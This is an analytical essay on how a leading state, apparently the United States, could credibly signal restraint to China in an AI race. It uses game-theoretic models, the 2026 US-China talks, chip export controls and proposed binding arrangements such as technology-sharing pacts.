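One example of a sunk cost would be a large American programme, paid for this year, to equip Chinese hospitals with medical AI. A leader that planned to exploit its dominance would have a stronger reason to pay for it than a restrained leader would. In the running example, the two states are evenly matched today, a war is worth 4 to each, and the whole good is worth 10. Suppose they split the good equally until the leader becomes dominant in the second period. A restrained leader would then continue the equal split, while an exploiting leader would take everything.

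| | Value if the laggard attacks now | Value if the laggard waits | Most the leader would pay to prevent an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained leader | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Exploiting leader | 4 | 9.5 | 5.5 |

Both leaders would pay up to 1 unit to prevent an attack, so the laggard learns nothing from a payment of that size. Only the exploiting leader would pay 3. A very large gift might therefore be a bad sign, because a leader with modest plans for its dominance would not find the gift worth the money.

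Patell and Guest prove the general result for two types of leader that would lose the same amount from a war. No sunk cost can be both high enough to deter the aggressive type and low enough for the restrained type to bear. The incentives are the reverse of those in Fearon's 1997 article, where a state tries to show that it would fight, for instance by mobilising troops. There, a state that really cares about the dispute gains more from being believed, so it will accept a higher cost. With a promise of restraint, a state that plans to break the promise gains the most from being believed.

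The result could change if the restrained leader dreaded war far more than the exploiting leader did, perhaps because it cared about the people who would die on both sides. In the example, the restrained leader would have to lose more than 5.5 units from a war instead of 1. The laggard would also have to know this, but a leader's dread of war is about as hard to observe as its plans for dominance.

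Installment costs have the same weakness. Quek's example is the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's territory. An American government might similarly commit to funding an AI safety laboratory in Shanghai for twenty years. An exploiting leader would accept that expense to reach dominance. Patell and Guest assume that the leader would have to keep paying, but a dominant state could probably stop. The commitment would then cost an exploiting leader less than an honest one.

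Some spending would be a poor signal because the United States would have other reasons for it. For example, the United States could put more researchers to work on making AI models follow published rules, including rules about respecting other countries. But Patell and Guest point out that AI companies and governments want obedient models anyway. Chinese officials would have to guess how much of the money Washington would have spent without any interest in reassuring them.

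### Costs that depend on the leader's later conduct

A leader ties its hands when it arranges to suffer if it breaks its word. The usual example is a public promise that the government would be embarrassed to break. The United States has already pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972. Patell and Guest suggest adding this principle to model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their AI systems to behave. If the government had to follow a public procedure to remove it, other countries would get some warning and the president would face some criticism.

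In the example, an exploiting leader would gain 4.5 by taking everything instead of continuing the equal split. If the penalty for doing so is worth at least 4.5 today, even that leader will keep its promise. Both kinds of leader will therefore make the promise. The laggard won't learn which kind it faces, but it can safely wait because either would keep the promise. So a promise can be credible without revealing the leader's intentions, provided that the penalty is large enough and will still hurt after power has shifted. A damaged reputation alone probably would not hurt enough by then.

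Patell and Guest find one case in which tied hands would also reveal intentions. An aggressive leader might fear that the laggard could catch up and threaten it if it left its dominance unused. If that fear were strong enough, the leader would rather fight now than be bound. In the example, this requires an expected loss of at least 1 from restraint and a penalty of at least 5.5. The aggressive leader would then refuse to sign a promise that a restrained leader would sign. Its refusal would reveal its intentions to the laggard, which would respond by attacking, so the signal would prevent a war only if the leader was restrained.

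The leader pays reducible costs up front and can recover them later. In Quek's example, a state builds bomb shelters, which repay some of their cost if it goes to war. To signal restraint, a leader would need to recover its costs by staying at peace. It might, for example, hand valuable computer chips to a third party and lose them if it attacked anyone. The deposit must be as large as the penalty in the previous case, at least 4.5 in the numerical example, but it does not depend on voters or foreign governments wanting to punish the leader. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals, though governments have hardly any experience with them. In their model, the leader also loses the deposit if the laggard attacks anyway, so it would be reluctant to pay unless it expected the deposit to reassure the laggard.

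Some reassurances could backfire by making dominance look more likely. Patell and Guest propose that Congress should get fuller reports on secret weapons programmes that use advanced AI, and acknowledge that this might suggest such weapons were coming. Suppose the laggard thinks there is a 30% chance that the leader will become dominant and expects to get nothing if it does. By the formula used earlier for a half-believed promise, waiting is worth 4.15, slightly more than the 4 it expects from war. If an announcement raises the laggard's expected share to 0.1 but also raises its estimate of the chance of dominance to 50%, the value of waiting falls to 3.7 and the laggard attacks. Patell and Guest think the benefits would probably outweigh this risk, because a new oversight rule is only weak evidence that a decisive advantage is near.

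### When the rival is unsure

In the models above, the leader will become dominant unless someone stops it. China's leaders may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, or that it would use one against them. Patell and Guest argue that weaker signals might be enough in that case, because the United States would only have to keep China's fears below the level at which an attack seems worthwhile.

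In the earlier case, the laggard attacks if it puts the risk of being trampled above 10%. If China is certain that the United States will become dominant and thinks there is a 60% chance that a dominant United States would turn on it, American signals have to reduce that 60% to 10% to prevent an attack. Suppose instead that China thinks there is only a 50% chance that dominance is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that the United States will achieve it. The overall risk is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 15%, and American signals only have to reduce the 60% to 40%.

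Doubt does not make a sunk cost informative, because an exploiting leader with some chance of dominance still has more reason to incur it than a restrained one. But a modest penalty for breaking the promise could help if leaders differ in how much they want to dominate. Some might be mildly tempted, and a penalty worth 1 unit would deter those who stood to gain less than that. If these leaders accounted for a third of the danger, the 60% would fall to 40%.

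Ordinary conduct might help too. Suppose a restrained American government would behave considerately in nine disputes out of ten, and an aggressive one in seven out of ten. Each considerate act is weak evidence, but four in a row would lower China's estimate of the chance that the government is aggressive from 60% to about 35%, and eleven would lower it to 10%. Private companies' conduct might also count. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

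The calculation overstates the case for trusting the leader because it counts each dispute as independent evidence. An aggressive government that understood how much it would gain by being trusted could behave well in all of them. Good behavior is better evidence when officials don't yet expect dominance, since they then have less reason to fake it.

The doubts may also disappear as AI improves. If China came to think that dominance was 80% likely to be possible, and that the United States would then be 80% likely to achieve it, China would hold back only if it thought the chance of aggression was below about 16%. Signals that had been strong enough a year earlier would then be too weak, even if American intentions had not changed. Patell and Guest's case for modest signals is informal, since all their formal models assume that the leader gains its advantage if the laggard waits. Their case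 is most persuasive for the next few years, while both governments are still unsure what AI can do.

### The US-China talks of 2026

Statements that a speaker can make without giving anything up are called cheap talk. They can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road have no reason to lie about which side they will take. But a leader would like its rival to believe it will share, whether it wants to share or to exploit the rival.

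Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out the two governments' September texts on the AI dialogue and the incident channel. The texts are almost identical, except that they use different names for the technology and the American one schedules the next exchange "by" November instead of in November. The exchange is called "next" apparently because the two sides had discussed AI during trade talks just before the September summit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described those discussions as candid and constructive. CBS News reported that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

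The US and Chinese governments both want to avoid accidents and misunderstandings, so even cheap talk can help prevent them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

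It is unclear whether officials held the round of the dialogue due in November. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as upcoming. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, but neither Bessent's account of that meeting nor the official Chinese one mentions a session of the dialogue.

After Shenzhen, Bessent announced a further agreement on military AI, telling CNBC that both sides had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The vaguer Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication about AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control,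 but does not mention an agreement about military operations. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both militaries have their own reasons to keep people in command, so the promise requires little sacrifice. It also doesn't limit what those people may order, so an American president who meant to exploit a decisive advantage could do so with a person involved in every operation.

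Neither government appears to have made a concession that a state planning to exploit its lead would have refused to make. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. In the week of the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

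Xi's statements are no better as evidence of what China would do if it led. He urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But a trailing country benefits if the leading country slows down, so it has reason to ask for safeguards whether or not it would accept them once ahead.

Patell and Guest see talks like these as a complement to costlier measures. Officials need somewhere to negotiate those measures, and regular contact might help the United States find out whether China believes American promises. Otherwise, the United States might not learn that it had failed to reassure China until China attacked.

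The incident channel could also become more informative if either government used it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. A government that reported a serious failure in one of its best models would embarrass itself and might reveal how advanced the model was. A leader counting on surprise would be more reluctant to make such a report, so a prompt and accurate warning would give the laggard some evidence of the leader's intentions.

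## Chip export controls as evidence of intentions

American chip policy gives Chinese leaders more evidence of how a dominant United States would behave than the US-China talks of 2026, which gave them little. Since 2022 the US government has repeatedly had to decide how much of the hardware behind its AI lead to let China buy. Selling chips narrows the lead, while withholding them costs American companies revenue and annoys countries caught between the two. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that a country unwilling to sell chips today would share something far more valuable after becoming dominant.

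### Chip policy since 2022

The United States used to aim to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. In September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that this was no longer enough and that he wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Three weeks later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the restrictions in October 2023. The official text, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), gives China's military modernisation and surveillance as the reasons for the original controls.

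In January 2025, in Biden's last days in office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended chip export licensing to most of the world. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips fairly freely. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Every other country had a national cap. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained that vetted companies from the allied countries could build large data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries without using up the host country's cap. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of some advanced closed models.

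The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials complained that it would have downgraded dozens of countries "to second-tier status", and promised to work with "trusted foreign countries" instead. They also warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips and about letting American chips train Chinese models. In July, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers packages of chips, models and applications with government support. One stated aim was to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

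China also regained some access. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell it the H200, which is older than Nvidia's best chip, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), formalised the change and took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS now considers each licence application for such chips instead of presuming that it will refuse. Sellers must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders, and an American laboratory must test the chips before export. Shipments of each product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.

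Chinese companies operating outside China were a separate problem, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had dropped the diffusion rule without replacing it, which seemed to let them obtain advanced chips for their foreign data centres. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that nobody knew how many chips had reached them in the following year. At the end of May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance that exporters still needed licences to supply these companies. It said this requirement predated the diffusion rule, so dropping the rule had not lifted it.

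Chinese companies could also rent American chips from someone else. BIS held in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A new rule narrowed that exception on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) reported that the rule took effect on publication, without the usual wait for public comments.

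Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure for chips. An H200 scores about 15,800, so this is roughly 760 of them. The threshold applies to linked data centres as well as single sites, and data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks chips sent there might end up in China. It formally removes most of the diffusion rule, including the restriction on model weights.

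### What a Chinese official could infer

Suppose a Chinese official thinks the United States is equally likely to be a sharer, which would keep its promise once dominant, or a hoarder, which would not. The official then sees it restrict chip sales. A hoarder would almost certainly do this, say 95% of the time. But a sharer probably would too. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both proposed sharing with China after winning, and both wanted to keep chips from it in the meantime. If a sharer would impose controls 80% of the time, Bayes' rule gives the official's new estimate that the United States is a sharer:

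(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.40 / 0.875 ≈ 46%.

So the controls lower the estimate by only four percentage points. If the United States had sold the chips freely, the estimate would have risen to 0.10 / 0.125 = 80%, because only one hoarder in twenty would have done so.

A hoarder might also sell chips for the money. If commercial pressure makes hoarders sell 15% of the time instead of 5%, unrestricted sales raise the estimated chance that the power intends to share to only 57%.

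| Assumption | Sharer imposes controls | Hoarder imposes controls | Belief in sharing after controls | Belief in sharing after free sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80% | 95% | 46% | 80% |
| Hoarders sell more often for profit | 80% | 85% | 48% | 57% |
| Sharers seldom impose controls | 40% | 95% | 30% | 92% |

The last row is for an official who thinks a country with good intentions would usually sell chips for civilian use. This official would see the same controls as fairly strong evidence of hoarding. American and Chinese officials could therefore agree on every fact in the history of chip policy and still draw different conclusions, because they disagree about what a well-meaning leader would do during a race.

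The official also should not treat each tightening as new evidence. In the starting case, three independent decisions to impose controls would lower the official's estimate of the chance of sharing to 37%. But the rules of 2023 and 2026 partly closed gaps in the 2022 policy. If a government that had adopted the first controls would almost certainly have closed those gaps whatever its long-term plans, the later rules add very little evidence about those plans.

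The H200 licences come closest to a gesture of restraint. Another EconoTimes report, which appeared alongside the outlet's *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), said that US records showed approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China. That would be a large number even if not all of them were delivered. But the government had arranged to take a share of the revenue, and Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had lobbied Trump to allow sales, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. BIS also wrote the conditions so that China's computing capabilities would not exceed America's. A government that intended to keep the benefits of AI for itself could therefore have approved the same sales.

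A government that intends to share could also sell older chips under a cap. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests offering other countries older AI systems, which follows the same principle. One would expect the H200 decision whether or not a government intended to share, so it should not change the official's estimate much. The apparent opening for Chinese companies abroad should change it even less, since BIS said it had never meant to allow those sales.

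Domestic politics also makes the November rule harder to interpret. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang, who had just left Nvidia. The scandal partly concerned Nvidia's business with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that built data centres in Southeast Asia and sold their computing power to Chinese technology companies. Under that kind of political pressure, a government that intended to share might have issued the same rule as one that intended to hoard.

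Officials within the administration also disagreed about the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own rules, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes this one to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as evidence that the White House had forced the rule on a reluctant Commerce Department. If he is right, the rule gave China some evidence of which officials were winning the argument in November 2026. Those officials may not be in charge if the United States ever gains dominance.

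The details of the controls could be better evidence of intentions than their existence. The November rule may exempt data centres that run commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people, if the centres report on their activities. An exemption for Chinese hospitals or drug research would be more relevant to a promise to share medicines. A country that planned to hoard the benefits of AI might still grant this exemption if the chips were easy to monitor, but it would have more reason to refuse than a country that planned to share them.

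### What the controls do to the balance of power

Export controls can also make a power shift larger, whatever they reveal about American intentions. We can separate these two effects using the earlier example of a half-believed promise, in which the laggard saw a 50% chance that the leader would become dominant and a 50% chance that a dominant leader would keep its promise of a 0.4 share. Waiting was worth 4.15 to the laggard, slightly more than the 4 it expected from war.

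Suppose the leader now imposes controls. If they only reduce the laggard's belief in the promise from 50% to 46%, waiting is worth 4.07 and the laggard still waits. But if they also raise the chance of dominance from 50% to 60%, waiting is worth 3.79 and the laggard attacks. Most of the fall comes from the higher chance of dominance, since waiting would be worth only 3.88 even if the laggard's belief in the promise had stayed at 50%.

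An American official's explanation that the controls are compatible with sharing would address only the smaller part of the problem, because China could fully accept it and still be worse off.

It is hard to measure how much the controls have increased the American lead. In early 2025, IAPS's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework* cited Epoch AI's finding that only three of the 29 known models trained at the scale of OpenAI's GPT-4 were Chinese. By November 2026, US senators were citing estimates that China's best AI was six to nine months behind. China has therefore stayed fairly close with much less computing power, which suggests that the controls have not yet produced a gap in models as large as the gap in computing power.

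The effect might even reverse. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but pushed China into a national effort to make its own chips. He reported that Chinese chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held at least 90% before 2023. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026. But each of these chips is much weaker than Nvidia's best, and Chinese factories still lack the most advanced chipmaking machines. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei is still far behind Nvidia in total computing power.

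If Chan is right about the longer term, the controls would widen the American lead for some years and then narrow it. This would be dangerous if AGI arrived while the lead was still widening. China would be furthest behind just when the chance of American dominance was greatest, and would know that it might be only a few years from catching up. If AGI took longer, the controls might leave China more secure than if it had kept buying Nvidia's chips.

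Controls could also help the two countries reach a deal, because the United States would have less to offer if it had already sold China the chips. Unlike most of the wealth the leader promises to share, chips already exist, and China wants them. The United States could offer them while China can still verify delivery and retaliate if they don't arrive.

The United States and China have already shown that they can bargain over export controls. In September 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its blacklist to many subsidiaries of listed companies. China responded in October with sweeping new controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, each government suspended its new measure for a year. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) implements the American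 suspension. But both governments kept the ability to bring the measures back, and neither gave up any power for good. Washington also can't offer a control in exchange for an AI agreement if it has already traded that control for rare earths.

### How the two governments explain the controls

American officials have changed their explanation over time. The 2022 controls were supposed to keep AI chips away from China's armed forces and surveillance agencies, which is compatible with letting Chinese civilians benefit from AI. Sullivan's speech had already gone further, since a lead "as large as possible" would include civilian uses. BIS spoke of maintaining "global AI dominance" in May 2025, and it opened its H200 rule by citing the need to keep America's technological superiority. The November rule, as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson,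 2026), is meant to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models with American chips, whoever the models are for.

A planner in Beijing might take the broader aim as a sign that the US wants to hold China back generally. But military and civilian AI run on the same chips, so officials who cared only about military uses might also have to restrict general training. Aschenbrenner, too, would want the large lead that Sullivan described before making his offer. So these statements are better evidence of how large a lead American officials want than of what they would do with it.

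Chinese officials describe the controls mainly as economic aggression. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesperson accused the US of suppressing China's high-tech industries and interfering in its trade with other countries. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). This was only days before Trump and Xi were due to meet, as Stanciuc noted in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026).

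In that last complaint, China accuses the US of breaking a promise. Neither ministry said exactly which promise it meant. If Xi believed that Trump had agreed to hold off on new chip restrictions, the rule would be stronger evidence against trusting a promise to share than any in the Bayesian example, because it would show the US breaking a promise while China could still retaliate. If there was no such understanding, the complaint is ordinary diplomatic pressure.

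Neither ministry mentioned a bid for permanent dominance. This fits Chan's view that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through the economy and are not trying to reach AGI. A government that thinks this way would see chip controls as familiar trade pressure, and would have little reason to respond by bombing a data centre rather than building chip factories. But public statements by two ministries are a poor guide to what Chinese military planners think privately.

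In 2026 the two governments also began arguing about access to the models themselves. The dispute concerns distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chan reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all documented large campaigns to distil their models, and that Anthropic attributed the campaigns against its own models to several Chinese labs, including DeepSeek. In July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

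The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Chan thinks it can improve a model only to a limited extent. He gives more credit to Chinese engineering, including models that use only part of their network for each piece of text and so need less computing power. Stopping distillation would widen the US lead considerably if the official is right, but would make less difference if Chan is.

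The dispute over distillation shows a practical difficulty with promising to share. Giving a rival access to a model also gives it material for training its own, so even a leader that sincerely meant to share would have reason to limit access if it wanted to stay ahead. China should therefore not read much hostility into the American objections, but it should expect any access that a dominant United States offered to come with monitoring and restrictions, and value the promise accordingly. The distillation that American officials have documented consists of companies breaking other companies' terms of service. That is a weak basis for predicting how the Chinese state would treat a treaty, though the officials might see it as evidence that China would cheat.

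### China's open models and offers of help

Chinese companies have shared more freely than American ones in one respect. Many of them release the weights of their models, so anyone can download, modify and run them. A developer such as DeepSeek can't take back a model once people have downloaded it. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Developers from Japan to Africa build on Chinese models, and so do American companies such as Airbnb.

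China's willingness to let its companies release open-weight models is weak evidence of what it would do if it led, for the same reason that H200 sales are weak evidence about the United States. A company that is behind can win users and attract developers by giving its models away. If a future Chinese sharer would allow such releases 95% of the time and a future hoarder 85% of the time, seeing them raises a 50% estimate that China would share to only 53%. Openness also seems to depend more on commercial position than on nationality. In 2025, Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model that year, while OpenAI released some open-weight models. A better test would be whether Beijing let its companies publish a model that was clearly better than anything the United States had.

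Washington has treated Chinese AI models with suspicion. In October 2026 it ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI from Chinese companies, and China's commerce ministry objected that those companies provide safe and reliable services (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). Beijing was similarly suspicious in 2025, when it discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip that Washington had cleared for sale. Each government worried that accepting the other's technology would make it dependent or expose it to spying. An offer to share AI after one side had gained dominance would meet the same suspicion, with much more at stake.

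China has also offered training and technical help to developing countries. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping them develop their ability to use AI. The United States supported it, which suggests that neither government thought it required much sacrifice. A year later Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and China suggested Shanghai as its home. If the organisation only held conferences and ran training courses, it would suit China equally well whether China planned to share or to hoard. If China agreed that other members could outvote it, or that it would have to give them access to its best systems, that would be better evidence that it intended to share, because a government that planned to hoard would have reason to object.

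The best evidence of how China would use an AI lead may come from rare earths, most of which it refines. In October 2025, it claimed the right to require licenses for some goods made abroad that contained even small amounts of them. American officials called this coercion, much as Chinese officials describe American chip controls. China was retaliating, and it suspended the measure within weeks as part of a bargain, so the episode doesn't prove that it would exploit an AI lead. But if American officials judge both countries by their export controls, they can't conclude that China is more generous than the United States when it is ahead.

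### Countries outside both camps

Countries such as Brazil, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates have to decide how far to build their economies around foreign AI. The terms they are offered matter less to them than whether those terms will last.

American export terms have changed several times. The diffusion rule capped chip exports to most of the world, including some members of the European Union, and the European Commission objected that the whole bloc should be able to buy American chips without limits. Four months later the new administration dropped the caps and promised better treatment for trusted countries. Eighteen months after that, it imposed licence requirements on five countries that had been under the caps. One of them was Malaysia, which had tried to address American concerns in July 2025 by requiring permits for anyone who re-exported American AI chips.

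The Emirates got better terms. In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved them into a more favoured group of countries, so exporters can ship more goods there without applying for individual licences. The Emirates had pledged enormous investments in the United States and were hosting American data centres. Other governments might conclude that Washington rewards money and close alignment more than efforts to police the chip trade.

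The November rule also favours American companies over foreign ones in the same country. Morrison Foerster explains that the new licence requirement for the five countries excludes sales to qualifying companies with American headquarters, as long as the seller reports them. A Singaporean company may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor in Singapore can buy without one. Singapore's government would have reason to think that the US government is willing to share the use of AI but prefers to keep ownership in the United States.

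Like Kydland and Prescott's inventors, companies that built data centres for Chinese customers invested under one set of rules, and the government changed those rules after the money was spent. BIS maintains that some of the earlier arrangements were already illegal, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable. Either way, a country that reorganised its hospitals or its army around American AI would have far more to lose from a change in the rules than a data centre operator.

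On 20 November, the day after the rule took effect, Trump told reporters, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries". He promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that put data centres abroad, but gave no details and said he had not briefed his own officials, according to EconoTimes. The rule allows such data centres with a licence, and the American AI Exports Program exists partly to promote them. A foreign minister would have had trouble working out what American policy was that week, and would have even more trouble predicting it under a president with a decisive strategic advantage.

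For now, these countries can respond to bad terms by turning to China, whose cloud companies are expanding in emerging markets, according to Chan. That gives both suppliers a reason to treat them well. Good treatment today is therefore weak evidence of how either would behave after winning, when these countries would have no other supplier to turn to.

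## Arrangements that would make the promise binding

A laggard can learn little from gifts and gestures, because a leader that planned to exploit its dominance would gain even more from making them than an honest leader would. A binding arrangement avoids this problem because it constrains a dishonest leader too. It either imposes a material penalty for breaking the promise or makes breaking it impossible. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls a penalty for non-compliance a "soft" commitment device and compares a "hard" one to burning one's boats.

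Any such arrangement raises four questions: whether it would still work after power had shifted, whether the laggard could verify it, whether the leader could undo it, and whether the leader would accept it. An arrangement the leader could never undo would reassure the laggard most, but the leader would have the most reason to refuse it.

| Arrangement | Does it survive the power shift? | Can the laggard verify it? | Can the leader undo it? | Would the leader accept it? |
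|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share technology while the laggard can still race | No, it ends at dominance | Partly | Yes, but a race would follow | If its lead is moderate |
| Hand over money, chips or models early | Yes, but chips and models lose value | Yes | It could freeze money, but not easily recover chips or models | In small amounts |
| Leave a deposit abroad | Only if the deposit is hard to replace | Yes | Perhaps, by force | Unlikely today |
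| Build limits into chips, AI systems or weapons | Only if later versions have them too | Not yet | By building versions without limits | More readily than giving up its lead |
| Share control of AI development | Only if other members can physically stop the leader | Largely, from inside | By seizing what is on its territory | Least likely |

### Keeping the laggard able to race

Stafford and Trager propose a pact that relies on the laggard's threat to start racing again. In their 2022 model, two states build up knowledge about AI one discovery at a time. In every period, each state decides whether to fund research, which may produce a discovery. Any discovery could be the one that creates "transformative AI", and nobody knows in advance which. The state that makes that discovery collects a benefit in every later period, while the other suffers a loss. Research also occasionally causes accidents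 that hurt both states.

Under the pact, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both go back to racing. The leader gains because it no longer has a competitor for transformative AI, and the laggard gains a growing stock of technology without paying for research. The pact also leads to fewer accidents.

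Whether both sides keep to the pact depends on how far apart they are. In one example, research produces a discovery 40% of the time, each discovery has a 10% chance of being the transformative one, and losing harms a state four times as much per period as winning would benefit it. The pact then holds only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather stop sharing, because a race poses little risk to it. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

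Higher stakes can help a pact hold. In this example, if the harm from losing is only as large as the gain from winning, the pact fails whatever the gap between leader and laggard, because the leader has less to lose in a race. The Goldilocks effect doesn't always apply, though. If AI's everyday uses bring little profit, a laggard that is far enough behind will give up racing even if the leader shares nothing. If those uses are very profitable, a pact fails at every gap.

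Promised payments can fail where technology-sharing works, because payments don't stop the gap from growing, and the leader will stop paying once the laggard is too far behind to race. Suppose the laggard reaches that point when it is six discoveries behind, and the gap grows by one a year. At five behind, it would expect the payments to stop the next year, so it would race while it still could, and the leader would have no reason to pay it that year either. The same reasoning applies at four behind and at every earlier stage, so the two never make a deal. If the leader shares technology instead, the laggard's threat to race remains as credible in the tenth year as in the first. Payments can still work if discoveries come slowly, and in some cases only payments work.

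The pact can also hold when monitoring is poor. In one version of the model, the laggard can research in secret, but it may choose not to if transformative AI is a long way off or an accident would expose the research. In another, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over technology on a fixed schedule. This works in some cases, but the laggard can't distinguish a leader that has nothing new to share because of bad luck from one that is cheating.

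The model stops when one state reaches transformative AI. The leader keeps that last discovery to itself, and the laggard can no longer race. So the pact gives the leader a reason to share only until it becomes dominant. The laggard would be trading its chance of winning for benefits that might end abruptly. It would get a better deal if, as Mazarr expects, superintelligence arrives through many small steps with no single moment of victory, because it might then always be able to threaten to race.

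Stafford and Trager take the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as their precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a ban on spreading nuclear weapons technology. States without the bomb, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building one within a decade, objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. From 1967 the superpowers added guarantees of civilian nuclear cooperation, and most of these states eventually joined. Some scholars doubt that the United States ever saw civilian help as a concession it had to make to get the treaty, and some studies suggest that such help made weapons programmes more likely. But the states that gave up the bomb could still leave the treaty and build one, so their suppliers had a reason to keep cooperating.

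*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts American AI models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Nobody knows whether a pact would hold with a lead of that size, because the formal model measures the lead in discoveries rather than months. If AI speeds up AI research, a seven-month lead will amount to more discoveries, and the leader will have less reason to share.

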